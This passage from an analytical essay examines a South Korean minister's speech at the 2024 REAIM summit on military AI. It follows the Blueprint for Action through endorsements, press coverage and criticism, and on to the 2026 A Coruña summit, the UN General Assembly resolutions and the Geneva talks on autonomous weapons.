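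Governments probably found it easier to accept firm wording on nuclear weapons because the danger is obvious and few states have these weapons. If the same wording applied to every use of force, many more states would have to change how they fight. However, paragraph 9(e) is broader than Cho's clause because it covers the development, deployment and use of all military AI.

### Anchoring governance

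Finally, Cho asked governments to discuss a framework that would "anchor" the guardrails and actions. He said rapid progress in AI called for "agile governance" and that states could not achieve this alone.

The two metaphors conflict, since an anchor holds something still. Cho seems to have wanted stable principles, with detailed rules that governments could revise as the technology changed. Paragraph 18 of the Blueprint also recommends a "flexible, balanced, and realistic approach" that keeps pace with technology. This suited Cho's government, which opposed a new treaty on autonomous weapons, because treaties take years to negotiate and amend. But rules that are easy to revise are also easy to weaken, and neither Cho nor the Blueprint explains what would keep the principles in place when a government finds them inconvenient.

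The case for including companies and researchers is more practical. Reuters noted that the private sector drives most of the technology's development while governments make the main decisions. A defence ministry that buys a model from a company may depend on that company to explain how the model fails. The company also wants to sell the model, so one reason to include independent researchers is to check its advice. The Blueprint invites all these groups to take part in exchanges and share case studies, but does not specify what a company should do if an army uses its product irresponsibly.

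Four months earlier, in his *Opening Remarks AI Global Forum* (Seoul, 22 May 2024), Cho had also warned that fragmented efforts to govern AI lead to "a patchwork of regulations", which complicates compliance for industry and leaves the protection of civic rights unclear. He was talking about AI in general and mentioned REAIM as one of several forums in which South Korea was active.

He did not repeat the warning in September, although it also applied to REAIM, which was adding another non-binding text to a field that already had the Political Declaration and the Geneva talks. In paragraph 19 of the Blueprint, supporters acknowledge those efforts and others at the United Nations, and say they should be "synergistic and complementary". The best argument for REAIM is that it covers decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun think that states could reasonably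 add decision-support systems to existing talks on autonomous weapons, create a separate process for them, or take no special approach. A separate process would give the subject more attention but add to the patchwork of initiatives.

### Gaps between states

Cho appealed to "unity of purpose" and called for an inclusive approach, but he did not discuss how unequal states are in military AI. Some build their own systems, some buy them, and some may mainly face systems used by others. These states could agree on every principle in the speech and still differ greatly in their ability to act on those principles.

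Paragraph 14 of the Blueprint recognises that states are at different stages of adopting military AI and have different security concerns. Paragraph 15 stresses "capacity-building", meaning help with skills and institutions, especially for developing countries, so that they can participate fully in the discussions. In paragraph 16, supporters commit to cooperate on reducing the "knowledge gap" about responsible development and use. None of these paragraphs promises to narrow the gap in military power.

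Legal review is one area where countries need such help. Only a few have the capacity to review new weapons, according to *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. A small defence ministry that buys an AI-enabled drone may have no engineer who can question the manufacturer's test results. The 2026 Pathways to Action suggests regional centres of excellence, directories of contacts and technology cooperation, and acknowledges "existing asymmetries" between countries.

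## How the press and governments responded

The speech attracted little attention. On the first day reporters treated it as one item among several, and by the second they were writing about the Blueprint and China's decision not to endorse it. The experts who later assessed the summit also wrote about the Blueprint, and criticism of the speech is hard to find.

### Coverage of the speech

Reuters quoted the defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, first and at greater length, including his references to a slingshot and a "double-edged sword". It gave Cho one sentence, on legal review and human oversight of autonomous weapons. This was sensible, since these were the most specific measures in his speech. Reuters was careful to describe them as subjects for discussion, and Cho had not promised that the summit would adopt them.

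The Korea Times gave the speech more space. It named all three A's and quoted two passages, neither of which quite matches the foreign ministry's text. In the passage about AI as strategist and field commander, the differences are trivial, such as "soldier" for "soldiers". The other quotation differs more. In the official text, Cho wants a framework that will "anchor our guardrails and specific actions", but the newspaper's version has "outline specific actions", which suggests proposing actions rather than holding them in place. The newspaper also left out the next sentence, on "agile governance", without marking the gap. Cho may have departed from his script, so the newspaper isn't necessarily at fault.

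The defence ministry's misquotation about innovation and challenges is more serious. Asia Business Daily's *"Military Use of AI is a Double-Edged Sword"… Opening of REAIM Conference* (2024) contains nearly the same sentence, but as a paraphrase. The rest of the ministry's supposed quotation, about norms that protect peace, security and human dignity, is close to what Cho said.

The error matters a little because it makes Cho sound more balanced than he was. Anyone who cites the release to show that he praised military AI is relying on words he probably did not say.

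By the time the summit closed, news reports hardly mentioned the speech. Daum carried a long article on the summit's outcome that refers to the speech only in a photo caption. The article instead quotes Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, who told the ministerial roundtable that "not deploying an AI system can also come at high costs".

Song Tae-eun is a professor at the Korea National Diplomatic Academy, which trains the country's diplomats. Her paper *Achievements and Challenges of the REAIM High-Level Summit* praised the foreign and defence ministries for delivering a unified message on a delicate subject. It summarised the Blueprint in some detail but did not discuss the speech.

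### Who endorsed the Blueprint

The 61 states that endorsed the Blueprint included the United States, Japan, France, the United Kingdom, Pakistan and Ukraine. Lee reports in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out* that roughly 30 other governments sent representatives to Seoul but did not endorse it. In his closing remarks, Cho spoke of the "unequivocal support of more than 60 countries" and did not mention the others. Brekelmans was more candid, telling Lee that "we will never have the whole world on board" and that governments should discuss what to do about those that do not comply.

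Few Southeast Asian states endorsed the document, even though Singapore co-hosted the summit and had held one of the regional consultations. Besides Singapore, only Brunei and the Philippines had endorsed it by January 2025, according to RSIS.

China was the most important government that did not endorse the Blueprint. Its decision is puzzling, because it had endorsed the Call to Action in 2023 and, according to Just Security, was one of the 35 countries that agreed the Blueprint's text in advance. China took part in the ministerial roundtable, but its delegation was led by Ma Shengkun, a deputy director general in the foreign ministry's arms control department. He was a fairly junior head of delegation for a meeting with 38 participants of ministerial rank.

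Chinese officials explained their position in general terms. According to Global Times (2024), foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China wanted states to reach consensus through dialogue and build an "open, just and effective mechanism on security governance". The newspaper also accused Reuters and other foreign media of hyping China's decision as a sign of "stark differences of views". The word "stark" was Reuters' own judgement, but China had not endorsed the document.

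China may have declined to endorse the Blueprint mainly because the text overlapped so much with the US-led Political Declaration, which China had also declined to endorse, though this is only a guess. The paragraph on nuclear weapons is another obvious possible reason, but probably not the main one. RSIS noted that in November 2024, two months after the summit, the leaders of China and the United States agreed in Lima that people, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The Blueprint does go further, since it also covers actions that inform such a decision.

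China did not endorse the Blueprint, but its representatives privately expressed concern in one breakout session about Israel's use of AI in Gaza, according to Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024). Israel had not endorsed either REAIM document or the Political Declaration.

### Criticism of the Blueprint

Before the summit began, *Will REAIM live up to its…aims?* (2024), by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, called it "unlikely to deliver" on responsible use in practice.

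In an article for Carnegie Council, Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who moderated a panel in Seoul, wrote that the Blueprint's principles reflected "the lowest common denominator of agreement". She found it disappointing that about 30 governments would not endorse even those, and concluded that states still disagreed about what "responsible AI" means. Cho had asked the summit to break down the word "responsible", so her conclusion is the closest thing to an assessment of whether one of his requests was met.

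Rosen attributed the disagreement partly to democracies taking a more "values-driven" approach than authoritarian governments. That explanation does not fit Israel, or India, Brazil and South Africa, which had stayed out of the Call to Action in 2023.

Giacomo Persi Paoli, who leads work on security and technology at the UN's disarmament research institute, defended the Blueprint as "an incremental step forward" and told Lee that going "too fast, too soon" would drive many countries away. Rosen quoted him, followed by a reply from Alexi Drew, a technology policy adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross. Drew said that while people inside the summit accepted a timetable of years, just outside the doors "companies are actively selling the very systems" that needed regulation.

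The organisers' accounts support Drew's description. Korean companies promoted their products in the hotel lobby, and a photograph published by South Korea's Ministry of National Defense shows Kim and Cho at a state research agency's booth, watching a robot explore on its own.

Persi Paoli and Drew could both be right. A stricter text would probably have lost some endorsements, but if governments wait, they will find it harder to restrict systems that their armies have by then bought and learned to depend on. Paul Lyons, a former US Navy captain on Rosen's panel, argued instead that whoever moves first in AI "will assign those values", which is a reason to develop the technology quickly as well as to write rules for it.

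Rosen wanted governments to publish their policies on military AI, including declassified procedures for using it in decisions about force. She also proposed collections of case studies and shared interpretations of how the law applies to particular uses. Drawing on experience with drones, she suggested that policy guidance, rules of engagement and codes of conduct may protect people better in practice than new law. That view is in line with the position of Cho's government, which opposed a new treaty on autonomous weapons. But outsiders can judge whether an army follows such guidance only if its government publishes enough information, and armies are usually reluctant to disclose it.

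In January 2025, Manoj Harjani, a research fellow at RSIS, welcomed the Blueprint as a step forward but argued that it would achieve little unless countries committed money and staff to it. He suggested that each of the five host countries lead a working group on one issue, that endorsing states pay for the Global Commission to support this work, and that the regional consultations continue. His criticism also applies to the speech. Cho asked for "concrete actions" and promised that South Korea would keep the subject on the global agenda, but did not offer funding or propose an institution to do the work.

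### The third summit

The next summit was planned for the second half of 2025 but took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Its document, the Pathways to Action, received much less support than the Seoul summit's document.

| Summit | States attending | States endorsing | United States endorsed | China endorsed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Hague, 2023 | 80 | 57, a month later | Yes | Yes |
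| Seoul, 2024 | More than 90 | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 85 | 35 at first, 45 on a later list | No | No |

The figure of 35 comes from Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), which wrongly implies that China also opted out in 2023. The later list of states, in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), includes all five hosts of the Seoul summit and is about two-thirds European.

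Delegates told Dawn that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate. Yasmin Afina, who advised on the process, said some were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies. Her remark supports Persi Paoli's warning, but American policy on military AI had changed since Seoul, so the summit was not a clear test of that warning.

Brekelmans called the problem a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side would be better off if all showed restraint but fears being the only one to do so. Cho had presented growing hostility between states as a reason to write norms, but in A Coruña it also gave governments a reason to avoid them.

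In Seoul, Cho said that the Global Commission's recommendations would "further enlighten our way forward". The Commission published them in September 2025, but only two of the five main ones appear in the Pathways to Action, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). Governments accepted that ethical principles and international law should guide military AI, and that national policies should keep people responsible throughout an AI system's life. They left out a permanent forum for dialogue, a central network of experts, and a binding agreement on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

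RSIS says the last omission occurred because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. Yet four nuclear-armed states, the United States, France, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, had endorsed the Blueprint with its paragraph on human control. They may have been willing to accept the principle only if it was not binding.

The summit ended without any announcement of a fourth.

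### From REAIM to the United Nations

South Korea and the Netherlands had meanwhile taken the issue of military AI to the UN General Assembly, where all member states can vote. Daum reported that Kenya's defence minister, Soipan Tuya, told the Seoul roundtable her country would join them in leading the first UN resolution on the subject. The Assembly adopted it in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2 and asked the secretary-general for a report, which he published the following June.

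A second resolution passed in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). China neither opposed it nor abstained.

The United States had voted for the first resolution but objected that the second "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards a global governance regime with centralised control over AI (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The Assembly had decided only to hold three days of informal talks, so the American objection must have been mainly to where such talks might lead.

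These majorities are far larger than REAIM's, but governments give up very little by voting to discuss military AI. They commit to more by endorsing the Blueprint, because others can then judge them against its principles. The United Nations also suits countries that distrust norms made outside it.

The talks took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States. Speakers discussed AI already in use, including the Maven Smart System, which had helped US forces identify targets in Iran earlier that year. Many participants worried that faster decisions would leave less time for human judgement and cause unnecessary civilian deaths. Their proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep it out of decisions to kill people. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that they did not reach consensus and that Russia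 firmly opposed any binding measure. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that states use the following months to consider what the Assembly should do next.

In *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), Vestner and Cleobury thought the Geneva exchanges could grow into a more permanent forum that brings the scattered discussions together. They expected this to be difficult because many initiatives already exist and great powers are reluctant to make rules jointly. Such a forum would help with the "patchwork" Cho had complained of in May 2024.

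*UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that a third resolution includes a provision for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use. On 30 October 2026, 171 states supported the draft in the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and security, but the full Assembly must still adopt it. The dialogue resembles the permanent forum that the Global Commission had recommended, though the provision calls it "structured" rather than "permanent".

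### Autonomous weapons

The separate Geneva talks on autonomous weapons also made slow progress. In early September 2026, the 128 states in the process reached consensus on a document that could lead to future rules, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, but not South Korea, then proposed opening negotiations.

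The proposal failed. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that on 21 November states agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. This allows them to work on the contents of an agreement while they disagree about whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a "significant achievement" but accepted that others might view it less favourably. António Guterres, the secretary-general, had wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of 2026.

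Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. One critic, Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the article Cho quoted at the end of his speech, complained to ABC News that states had settled for talking about the issue "for the 14th year" while the weapons enabled atrocities. Under the consensus rule, any one of the 128 states can still block an accord in 2028.
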